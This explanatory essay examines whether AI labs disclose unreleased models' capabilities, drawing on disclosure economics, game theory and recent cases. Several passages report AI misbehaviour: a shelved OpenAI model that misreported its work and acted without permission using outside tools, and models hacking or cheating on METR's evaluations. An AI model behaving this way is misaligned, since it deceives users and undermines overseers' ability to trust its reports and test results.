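# Should AI labs disclose how capable their unreleased models are, and how do rivals respond when one does?

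## What is an unreleased model, and how far ahead of the public ones is it?

An unreleased model is an AI model that a company has trained but the public cannot use. People in the field call these companies labs, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Every model a lab sells was unreleased for a while, and some are never released. While a model is unreleased, the lab's staff may use it to write code or run experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, meaning that a system is available "exclusively for the developing organization".

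Outsiders cannot try an unreleased model. They learn about it from the lab's own publications, testers the lab lets in, leaks, and employees who talk to reporters. People disagree about how much labs should disclose, because many of the facts that a government or a worried public would want are also useful to rivals.

### The life of one model

The history of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, is unusually well documented, mostly in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A system card is a document in which a lab describes a new model's abilities and safety tests.

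Anthropic first trained the model on a very large amount of text and other data (pretraining), then shaped it into an assistant (post-training). During this process, Anthropic saved and tested snapshots. It also kept a "helpful-only" variant without the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. "The model" at this stage is therefore a family of versions with somewhat different abilities, and a quoted score can depend on which version was tested.

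Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very strong. With previous models, staff could use a snapshot as soon as routine tests looked acceptable. This time, Anthropic kept the model out of its agentic tools, which let a model act on computers by itself, for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. It then opened the model to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. The checks missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic found only as staff used the model.

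The public first heard of the model by accident. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*, a misconfigured content system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, and after *Fortune* broke the story, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with selected customers. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages. It kept the model off general sale and gave access to more than 40 organisations for defensive cybersecurity work only, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

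Labs have handled other models differently. By June, Anthropic had released a successor in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff use heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and which it has no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions it never means to sell.

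Outsiders could learn of a model at several points: when training shows that it will be strong, when staff start to use it, when outside testers receive it, and when the lab releases it or decides not to. Anthropic made no public announcement about Mythos Preview at either of the first two. The public's wait has varied a good deal between models. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, Buck counts about seven months from the end of GPT-4's pretraining to its release, and ten months that OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret.

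### Ways of stating what a model can do

The most common way to state a model's capability is a benchmark score, which is its result on a fixed set of problems with a fixed marking rule. Scores are easy to compare, but they become less informative once models pass a benchmark's thresholds. Mythos Preview passed the human performance thresholds on Anthropic's automated research tasks, as the models just before it had, so the tasks could no longer show where a model fell short. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. One of those tasks asks the model to speed up a piece of low-level code. Claude Opus 4.6, the older model, achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold. A lab could therefore show a large lead for the new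 model or no lead at all, depending on which accurate scores it published.

Combining many benchmarks helps somewhat. The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that places models and benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, a method from exam design. In this theory, a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability outgrows the difficulty of the test. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so a model that gets almost everything right could be slightly or enormously better than the tests require. Anthropic runs its own version of the index, with internal benchmarks added, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones. It found that its progress in the period leading up to Mythos Preview had been between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend.

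A time horizon measures a model's ability in terms of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defined it as the time people typically need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. A later METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the best public models at up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. One of the main researchers behind the original paper warned in a METR note (2026) that a horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate, not the length of time it can work unattended. The estimates have also become less stable as models run out of tasks hard enough to test them. When METR fixed one modelling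 mistake, the figures for recent models fell by as much as 20%, more than those for older models (METR, 2026).

Labs also report whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a level set in advance above which they promise to take more care. OpenAI, for example, said that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress, for instance by doubling its pace. These reports don't show how far a model is from the threshold. Labs can also redefine their thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy changelog shows that it clarified the definition of the research threshold in April 2026 and revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can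 also be a matter of judgment. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be below the research threshold mainly on the qualitative opinion of its responsible officer. A survey of 18 staff supported that conclusion, though one of them thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level researcher.

The share of a lab's research that a model can do seems more relevant for anyone worried about AI building better AI, but it doesn't measure how fast progress is. Anthropic argues that doubling each researcher's output would fall well short of doubling the pace of progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

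Finally, a lab can point to a result, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented in November 2026 with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. Readers can interpret such a result without an index, but it doesn't show the failed attempts, the computing cost or how much people steered the model.

### What a lab chooses when it discloses

A lab that discloses an unreleased model has to decide what to reveal, to whom, and when. It can admit that the model exists, publish scores, show a result, or let somebody use the model, and it can do some of these without the others. The Mythos leak revealed little beyond the model's existence and Anthropic's description of it. The system card then made scores public, but only the partner organisations got access. Anthropic disclosed that Model 2 existed and published some test results, but offered no outside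 access.

Choosing whom to tell is hard because rivals learn whatever the public learns. One option is to show an outside assessor more than the public sees. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers from the company's models, it worked from a version with five passages missing from the public text. METR had greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but more was cut from the public version. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions existed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), summarizes METR's main finding: capabilities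 were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Readers of the public version cannot retrace most of the reasoning behind that conclusion.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered events only up to 15 July, and staff already relied on Model 2 by then. A month's delay between a report's cutoff and its publication matters more now that models improve faster, and it gets too little attention.

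### How large is the gap?

The phrase "hidden frontier" comes from *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an August 2025 essay by Delaney and Acharya. They pointed out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the lab before release, and that OpenAI then had a model with gold-medal skill at the top school mathematics competition that it would not release for months more. They expected the gap between internal and public models to widen because, once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, selling access to it helps competitors catch up. Their argument about incentives is good, but they did not measure the gap, and Stix and colleagues, writing the same year, acknowledged that very little about internal deployment was public.

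Buck argues instead that competition pushes labs to release quickly, because few can afford to withhold a leading model while rivals sell theirs. His median guess was that working inside a lab is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That figure covers all safety-relevant knowledge, including training methods, so it is not an estimate of how far ahead the models themselves are. He also expects the pressure to release to reverse if one lab gets clearly ahead, for example because its models speed up its own research. The two views differ mostly over whether this has already happened.

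Model 2 provides the closest thing to a public measurement of this gap, but the results are inconsistent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's abilities, since Anthropic may have built it for internal work without focusing on general skills. That is plausible, but a guess. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

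On 24 November 2026, Axios published a much stronger claim in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told the reporter, Madison Mills, that both companies have models far more powerful than anything they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Neither company disputed the gap in the replies Mills reported.

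The article is decent evidence that a substantial gap exists, because so many people agree and the mathematical results support them, though alarmed employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. It provides almost no evidence of how many months or points the gap spans, since it gives no scores, dates or estimates of its size. "Far more powerful" might describe a model one release ahead or several, and it might refer to mathematics, hacking or everything at once.

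Outsiders cannot yet measure the gap between internal and released models the way they can measure gaps between released ones. For example, Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index.

Even if we knew an unreleased model's head start in months, we would still have to convert it into a difference in ability. The estimates here assume that internal models improve at the same rate as public ones. In 2025 Delaney and Acharya cited a doubling time of seven months for time horizons. At that rate, a three-month lead means a time horizon about 1.35 times as long (2^(3/7)). Kinniment and colleagues now report a doubling time of 3.6 months, and at that rate the same lead means a horizon about 1.8 times as long (2^(3/3.6)). So the gap in ability can grow even if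 the delay before release stays the same.

### Some terms from game theory

Whether a lab should reveal its position depends partly on how its rivals would respond. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. The *players* are the decision-makers, here mostly labs, and a *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player.

Suppose two labs each have a model nearly ready, and each can release it now or test it for another month. Using invented scores, each lab gets 3 if both test and 1 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest score, given what the others do. Here, a lab's best response is to test if its rival tests, since 3 beats 2, and to release if its rival releases, since 1 beats 0. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response, so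 nobody gains by changing course alone. This game has two equilibria, one in which both labs test and one in which both release. Both labs are better off when both test, but a lab that expects its rival to release will release too.

*Private information* is information that only one player has, such as how good its unreleased model is. Suppose a lab cannot see whether its rival has a model ready, and estimates the probability of a rival release as q. Testing is then worth 3(1 − q) on average and releasing is worth 2(1 − q) + q, so testing is the better choice only when q is below one half. If news raises the lab's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, the lab will release early, even though neither model has changed.

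## When does a lab gain by revealing what it has, and when by staying silent?

A lab that fears a rival's release might test its own model for longer if the rival told it that nothing was ready. Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly with salespeople and company managers in mind. They start from the surprising result that if outsiders can check a disclosure and it costs nothing to make, almost everyone discloses, including firms with little to boast about.

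### Why outsiders read silence as weakness

Economists call this result unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved it for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and wants to sell as much as possible. The salesman can withhold facts or be vague but cannot lie, perhaps because the buyer can try the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Sanford Grossman published a version the same year, and Milgrom acknowledges that their arguments are essentially the same.

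To apply the result to labs, suppose each lab's best unreleased model has a capability level between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. Each lab knows its own level and can prove it for free. Investors value a lab at their best estimate of its level, and every lab wants the highest valuation possible.

Suppose labs' capability levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If no lab disclosed its level, investors would value each one at 50, the average. Any lab above 50 would then gain by proving its level, so investors would conclude that a silent lab must be below 50 and value it at 25. Labs between 25 and 50 would then gain by disclosing, and the value of a silent lab would fall to 12.5. After two more rounds, it would be about 3. This would continue until every lab had disclosed except one at the very bottom, which has nothing to gain either way.

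Milgrom's proof is shorter. A lab can always prove its exact capability level, so it never has to accept a valuation below the true one. Investors are right on average, so if they undervalue no lab, they can't overvalue any either. They must therefore value every lab correctly.

In this equilibrium, the buyer assumes that any missing fact is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". This makes sense only if the buyer can tell that something is missing, and Milgrom assumes that the buyer can. In effect, the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

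### Two things that stop the process

In practice, companies withhold a lot of information. One explanation is that disclosure helps competitors. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a 1986 accounting paper, Ronald Dye defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows, a loss known as the proprietary cost. A lab might suffer this loss if it disclosed a result that showed rivals which line of research was working or which product to build next.

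Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the disclosure problem in 1983. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives a simple version in which every firm pays the same amount to disclose. Call the cost k, and let T be the level at which a lab is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Disclosing leaves that lab with T − k. If it stays silent, investors value it at the average level of all the labs below T, which is T/2. Setting the two equal gives

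T − k = T/2, so T = 2k.

With k = 10, labs below 20 stay silent and investors value them at 10. A lab at 15 would have only 5 left after paying to disclose, less than the 10 it gets by staying silent. If k is 50 or more, no lab discloses, because even a lab at 100 would be left with at most 50, which it could get by staying silent.

Labs as a group gain nothing from disclosing in this model. Investors' valuations average 50 whatever the labs do, and with k = 10, four labs in five each lose 10 points by disclosing. Smith points out that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Disclosure might still benefit society, because information that a firm loses money by revealing can be useful to others.

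The other explanation is that a silent lab may have no evidence to show. Dye proposed this in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed it three years later. Let q be the probability that a lab has no evidence. Such a lab can't prove that it has none, so labs with bad news can hide among the labs with no news. The lab at the cutoff must again be indifferent, which here means that its level equals the average level of all the silent labs:

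T = [50q + (1 − q)(T/100)(T/2)] / [q + (1 − q)(T/100)].

The cutoff is T = 100 × √q/(1 + √q), where q is the share of labs with no evidence. With q = 0.25, the cutoff is about 33. Out of 100 labs, 25 have no evidence, and their levels average 50. Of the 75 with evidence, a third, or 25 labs, are below 33, and their levels average about 17. Together the two groups average about 33, which matches the cutoff.

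Even if only one lab in a hundred lacks evidence, labs below 9 can still hide. But the cutoff never rises above 50, so a lab that can prove it is better than average always does. Real labs probably face both problems at once, and combining k = 10 with q = 0.25 raises the cutoff to 44.

| Cost of disclosing (k) | Chance of having no evidence (q) | Labs with evidence that stay silent | Investors' value for a silent lab |
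|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | Below 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.25 | Below 33 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.25 | Below 44 | 34 |

In all of these versions, strong labs disclose and weak ones stay silent. This result assumes that a lab has one audience and that the audience rewards strength.

### Several audiences at once

A lab's investors, customers and potential recruits like to hear that it has a strong model. But rivals, regulators and people who might want to steal the model hear the same news, and any of them may respond in ways that harm the lab. The amount of harm depends on what the lab reveals, so Smith warns against treating that harm as constant.

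According to Smith, perhaps the most important question is whether good news for the firm is good or bad news for its competitors. If a lab shows that it has cut its costs, the announcement pleases investors and may make rivals retreat. If the lab shows that a new kind of product sells well, rivals will want to sell it too. Disclosure theory predicts that a lab will reveal the lower costs and keep quiet about the product. A strong result from an unreleased model could be either kind of news. It may persuade rivals that they can't catch up, or show them that an approach they had doubted works.

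In 1990, Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton modelled how an established firm's disclosures can attract a new competitor. The firm knows whether its business is good, and a potential entrant has to decide whether joining is worth the cost. If entry is cheap or the entrant is already optimistic, it will probably come anyway, so the firm gains little from silence and reveals its good news for the sake of its investors. If entry is expensive or the entrant is pessimistic, silence may keep it out. By this logic, a leading lab has little reason to hide that AI models in general are improving, because its main rivals have already bet enormous sums on that improvement. It has more reason to keep quiet when its model turns out to be good at something few others have tried.

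Alfred Wagenhofer, also writing in 1990, found equilibria in which firms disclose only moderate values. In an invented example, labs' levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Labs can prove any level up to 80 without harm, but proving a higher one loses them 60 points, because rivals copy the approach, thieves target the model or a government restricts it. Labs above 80 then stay silent, and so do labs below about 43. Outsiders judge a silent lab by the silent labs' average, which is also about 43, so even a lab at 100 does better by staying silent than by disclosing and being left with 40. Nearly a third of the silent labs are among the very strongest. The example only works if nobody acts against a silent lab on suspicion alone, but it shows that outsiders can't safely treat silence as a sign of weakness.

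Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied a different problem in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), where the speaker has no proof to offer. Suppose that a lab gains 3 if investors believe its model is strong. If a regulator believes the same, the lab has to pay for extra security and testing. This costs a lab with a strong model 2 and a lab with a weak one 4, since the weak lab can't sell enough to cover the expense. In private, every lab would tell investors that its model was strong and the regulator that it was weak, so neither audience would learn anything. In public, a lab with a strong model gains 1 by saying so, while a lab with a weak model loses 1 by making the same claim, so both audiences can believe a public statement that neither could believe in private. A confidential report to a regulator loses this advantage unless the regulator can check it.

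### Where labs depart from the models

The unravelling argument holds only if outsiders can check what a lab discloses, but they can't run an unreleased model unless the lab lets them. Much of what labs say about such models is closer to the cheap talk that Farrell and Gibbons analysed.

Outsiders also have to know that a lab is holding something back. They do in a general sense, since anyone can assume that a leading lab has something better than what it sells, and few people would believe a lab that denied it. But a lab could plausibly say that it had no trustworthy measurement yet, and this excuse is becoming more believable as models outgrow their tests, as Anthropic's Model 2 did. In Dye's model, this raises q, which lets more labs stay silent.

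*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) describes a later theoretical result by Verrecchia that firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. If a benchmark barely separates a good model from an excellent one, a lab loses less by withholding the score.

A model's capability also takes more than one number to describe. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts, say five out of twenty. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the five most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the other fifteen are no better than the worst of those five. Labs probably do something similar when they pick benchmarks for an announcement. Sceptical readers can discount for this only if they know roughly how many tests the lab ran. If a lab tests dozens of abilities under several set-ups and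 publishes only ten results, readers can't tell how much to discount them.

The basic models also assume that a manager cares only about today's valuation and decides once. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and cites research finding that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often. A manager may want a reputation for candour, or worry about being sued for keeping quiet. Labs have both motives. They can also wait, which is useful when public news is on its way. A lab with a mediocre model can stay silent and hope that its next training run goes better or that a rival's release disappoints. Most AI models that a lab plans to sell will face public testing within months anyway.

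I would expect the decision to depend heavily on what outsiders already believe.

 

A lab gains more from disclosure the further its true capability exceeds what outsiders estimate, so the lab with the most to gain may be one whose public products have fallen behind but whose unreleased model is good.

### Announcing a product before it exists

Companies in many industries announce products before anyone can buy them, a practice marketing scholars call preannouncement. If the product arrives very late or never, people call it vaporware.

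The main commercial reason for a lab to reveal an unreleased model is to stop customers from buying a rival's. Suppose a customer must commit to one AI model for the next twelve months. The rival's model is available now and is worth 5 a month to the customer, or 60 over the year. The lab's model will be worth 8 a month after release. If it arrives in three months, the customer gets nine months of use, worth 72, and should wait. If the delay will be longer than four and a half months, the customer should buy the rival's model. A lab that privately expects a six-month delay therefore has a reason to promise three months, since an accurate date would send the customer to the rival.

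Announcing a model before its release also gives rivals time to respond, and it can hurt sales of the lab's existing products. The usual example is Osborne Computer, which went bankrupt in 1983 after it talked about its next machines and dealers cut their orders for the current one, though the company also had other problems.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that when customers want to use the same system as everyone else, announcing a product before its release can decide which technology wins. This effect is probably weaker for AI models, since many customers can switch quickly. It should be stronger for large companies signing long contracts and for investors, who often can't reverse a decision.

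### How states handle secret weapons

Governments face a similar choice with secret military capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) examine this choice in long peacetime competitions such as the Cold War. If a state reveals a capability, its adversary may find a way to counter it. If the state hides it, the adversary will be, in their words, "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". Most earlier scholars thought that states had few incentives to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary could respond effectively.

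Both conditions have rough equivalents for labs. Just as a state with a substitute loses less if an adversary neutralises the capability it revealed, a lab loses less by showing its current model if it already has a better one in training. As for countermeasures, a lab can often publish a result without explaining how it trained the model. Rivals then learn that the result is possible, but they are limited in what they can copy.

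Even so, knowing that something is possible can be valuable. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated the risk that technology spreads after a state reveals it. The equivalent risk for a lab is that a rival stops hesitating over an expensive experiment once it knows that somebody has made the idea work.

A lab can reveal some of its capabilities and keep others secret. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses four American programmes, including the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft, to show different ways governments choose what to reveal and when. The US Air Force flew the F-117 for years before admitting it existed. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* predicts that a state in a crisis will reveal a secret capability in certain situations, such as when it needs to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A lab whose public products have fallen behind is in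 a similar position.

The comparison with states is limited because a state reveals a weapon mainly to influence its adversary. A lab can profit from impressing investors and customers even if its rivals ignore the news, and it may prefer that they do. Labs therefore have more reasons to disclose than states do, and less control over who learns what they disclose.

### Evidence from ordinary companies

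The theory predicts that firms under more technological pressure from rivals will say less about the products they are developing. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Technological Peer Pressure and Product Disclosure*, using firms' voluntary press releases about product development. These are a better test than profit forecasts because competitors can use information about a future product.

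For each firm, Cao and colleagues added up its rivals' investment in technology, giving more weight to rivals whose products overlapped more with its own. They divided the total by the firm's own investment, added one and took the logarithm. If two firms had fully overlapping products and invested equally, each would score log 2, about 0.69. If one invested three times as much, it would score 0.29 and the other 1.39. The measure therefore describes the pressure on a particular firm, whereas a measure of concentration would give every firm in an industry the same score.

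Cao and colleagues found that firms under greater pressure disclosed less about their products, as the theory predicts. This supports the idea that proprietary costs keep firms quiet, and it is more direct evidence than any available for AI labs. But the finding is a correlation. A firm that invests less than its rivals may also have fewer products to announce, and it takes careful comparison to tell whether a firm is withholding news or has none. The sample also consisted of ordinary companies, few of which would have needed to raise money on the promise of future technology as much as AI labs do.

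Recruitment, by contrast, gives labs a reason to disclose. Cao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Technological peer pressure and skill specificity of job postings*, point out that technological competition makes firms more eager to hire, which gives them a reason to describe the skills they want in detail. Those details can also tip off a competitor. The incentive to disclose may be unusually strong for leading AI labs, because they compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom want to work with the best models.

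Competitive pressure could also lead firms to exaggerate. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, asks whether this pressure encourages "AI washing", in which firms overstate their AI work, or "hushing", in which they keep quiet about it. Both are consistent with the theory. A firm should be more inclined to keep quiet when its disclosures would be specific enough to help a rival, and to exaggerate when they would be too vague for anyone to check.

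### The model that OpenAI shelved

If labs disclose good news and hide bad news, the public will probably hear about their successes from the labs themselves and about their failures from leaks. A case from September 2026 seems at first to fit this pattern.

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of safety testing. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

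OpenAI confirmed the decision later the same day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Its annual developer conference was due to begin the next day (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026), and Gangwar thought OpenAI might otherwise have announced the model there (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

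The newspaper reported the bad news before the company confirmed it, but OpenAI had cooperated before the story came out. The report included an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained on the record what had gone wrong. Someone may have leaked the news to the reporter, after which the company gave its own account to limit the damage, or the company may have volunteered the story. It isn't clear from the published accounts which happened.

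Dye's model suggests that OpenAI could have kept quiet, since outsiders who didn't know a release was coming in October would not have noticed when it failed to arrive. One likely reason it spoke is that many employees knew about the cancellation, so it could not count on secrecy. A lab that expects a leak gains by explaining itself first, even when the news is bad.

It is also doubtful that the news was bad for OpenAI overall. Customers learned they would have to wait, and everyone learned that the model had been deceptive. But investors also learned that OpenAI had built something more capable than its best product and expected later models to be more capable still. Regulators heard that the company had held a model back for safety reasons. Rivals learned they had one less launch to worry about in October. Unravelling depends on everyone agreeing which news is good, and these audiences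 had reasons to disagree. Zeff's account also described the model's abilities much less specifically than test scores would have, so it gave competitors little to use.

Two other recent cases also break the simple pattern. The good news about Claude Mythos Preview first came out by accident, and Anthropic itself disclosed Model 2 and its own doubts about measuring the model. Two more cases do fit the pattern. A lab chose to present the good news of the Riemann proof, while employees' fears about unreleased models reached the public through anonymous interviews.

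A handful of cases like these can't show how often labs hide bad news, because if a lab shelves a model and nobody talks about it, outsiders never learn that it existed. To test the prediction properly, outsiders would need a list of every model a lab trained and decided not to release, with the date it told the public about each one.

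## How much does a disclosure prove?

In most of the models in the previous section, a lab either proves its capability level or stays silent. What labs publish about unreleased models usually falls between the two. For instance, OpenAI has released proofs that anyone can check, but outsiders can't run the model that produced them. A lab can also give the wrong impression without lying, so it helps to ask what a reader could still get wrong about the model even if every word of the disclosure is true.

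| What the lab offers | What outsiders can check | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| An executive's remark | Almost nothing | The words may mean less than readers assume |
| A survey of the lab's own staff | The questions, if the lab publishes them | Staff may misjudge the model |
| A benchmark the lab ran itself | The score, but only after release | The model may do much worse on unfamiliar problems, or much better with other tools |
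| A checkable result, such as a proof | Whether the result is correct | The model may fail on most similar problems |
| Tests by outsiders with access | The testers' record and whatever evidence they can publish | The testers may have seen only part of the picture |

The table lists evidence of a model's general capabilities, roughly from weakest to strongest. A checked proof is more certain than anything an outside tester can offer, but it establishes only that a theorem is true.

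### When outsiders have only the lab's word

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, GPT-5 had found ten existing papers that contained the answers, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains a public list of the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Weil deleted the post.

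GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published. That is a useful ability, but most readers would have taken the post to mean that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. Outsiders caught the error quickly because the problems were public and Bloom knew the subject. If an executive says that an unreleased model has transformed the company's research, nobody outside the company can check the claim in that way.

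Benchmark scores are more precise, but the lab still picks the version of the model, its tools and the number of attempts. It may also have trained the model on problems much like those in the test, which raises its score more than its ability on other problems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this complaint about tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. Outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models better behaved or just taught them to game the tests.

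A model can also cheat during the test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that in some apparently successful runs on METR's long tasks, the model had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. A lab that counted passes without reading the transcripts would unintentionally overstate what its model can do.

### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. By OpenAI's count, the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete certificate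 from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

The success rate depends on what counts as a success:

| Counted as a success | Number of problems | Share of the 4,000 posed |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean certificate | About 156 | 3.9% |

A 9.3% success rate is very high for open research problems. But the model produced nothing OpenAI chose to publish on about nine in ten problems, and readers could not have learned that from the manuscripts alone.

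OpenAI's earlier announcements gave readers less information. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, describes its results as "a selection of ten", which might come from twenty attempts or from thousands. When OpenAI announced in May that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős, it said that it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" and that "in this case" the model had produced a proof. That wording leaves out the results on the other problems.

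One of the October proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, and that an outsider has repeated the check. Readers can therefore accept the theorem without trusting OpenAI or knowing anything about the model.

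Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that this statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. That is fairly easy for a nine-line statement and takes longer for a problem that needs pages of new definitions. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had compared the formal statements with the original problems across the whole collection. Where a problem has no complete certificate, mathematicians have to check the proof in the ordinary way. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

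The published proofs don't show how much more OpenAI's model could solve with ten times the computing power. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, and the lab lets it try each problem ten times. It will solve 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, of the problems. Suppose a second model solves 9.6% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest. Either model would have produced a release about the size of OpenAI's, so the proofs don't show which one OpenAI's model resembles. With a hundred attempts per problem, the first would solve about 63% of the problems, while the second would still solve 9.6%.

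Lean makes repeated attempts more valuable because it can find the one correct proof among many failed attempts without a mathematician reading any of them. Where nobody can check answers as easily, such as in deciding which experiment to run, a model that is right once in a hundred attempts is close to useless.

The success rate depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, which are not a random sample of mathematics. The model would seem stronger than it is if most of the problems looked approachable, and weaker if most were hopeless. Leech and colleagues compare the October success rate with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The fivefold difference between the two rates is probably due in large part to the problems and the computing power, and only partly to the model.

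The success rate also varies within the October release. The results cover 90 of the top 500 mathematics problems in an AI-made ranking, so the rate on those problems is at least 18%, about double the overall figure. Famous problems may have more literature for a model to build on, and OpenAI may also have worked harder on them.

OpenAI said each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. If that average covers only the successes, and each failure cost as much as a success, then each published result cost nearly eleven times as much, or about $1,100 to $11,000. A few results could also have cost far more than the average. OpenAI said that the zeta function proof did not come from its standard procedure, and according to TechSpot, the company had earlier spent millions of dollars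 of computing on a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

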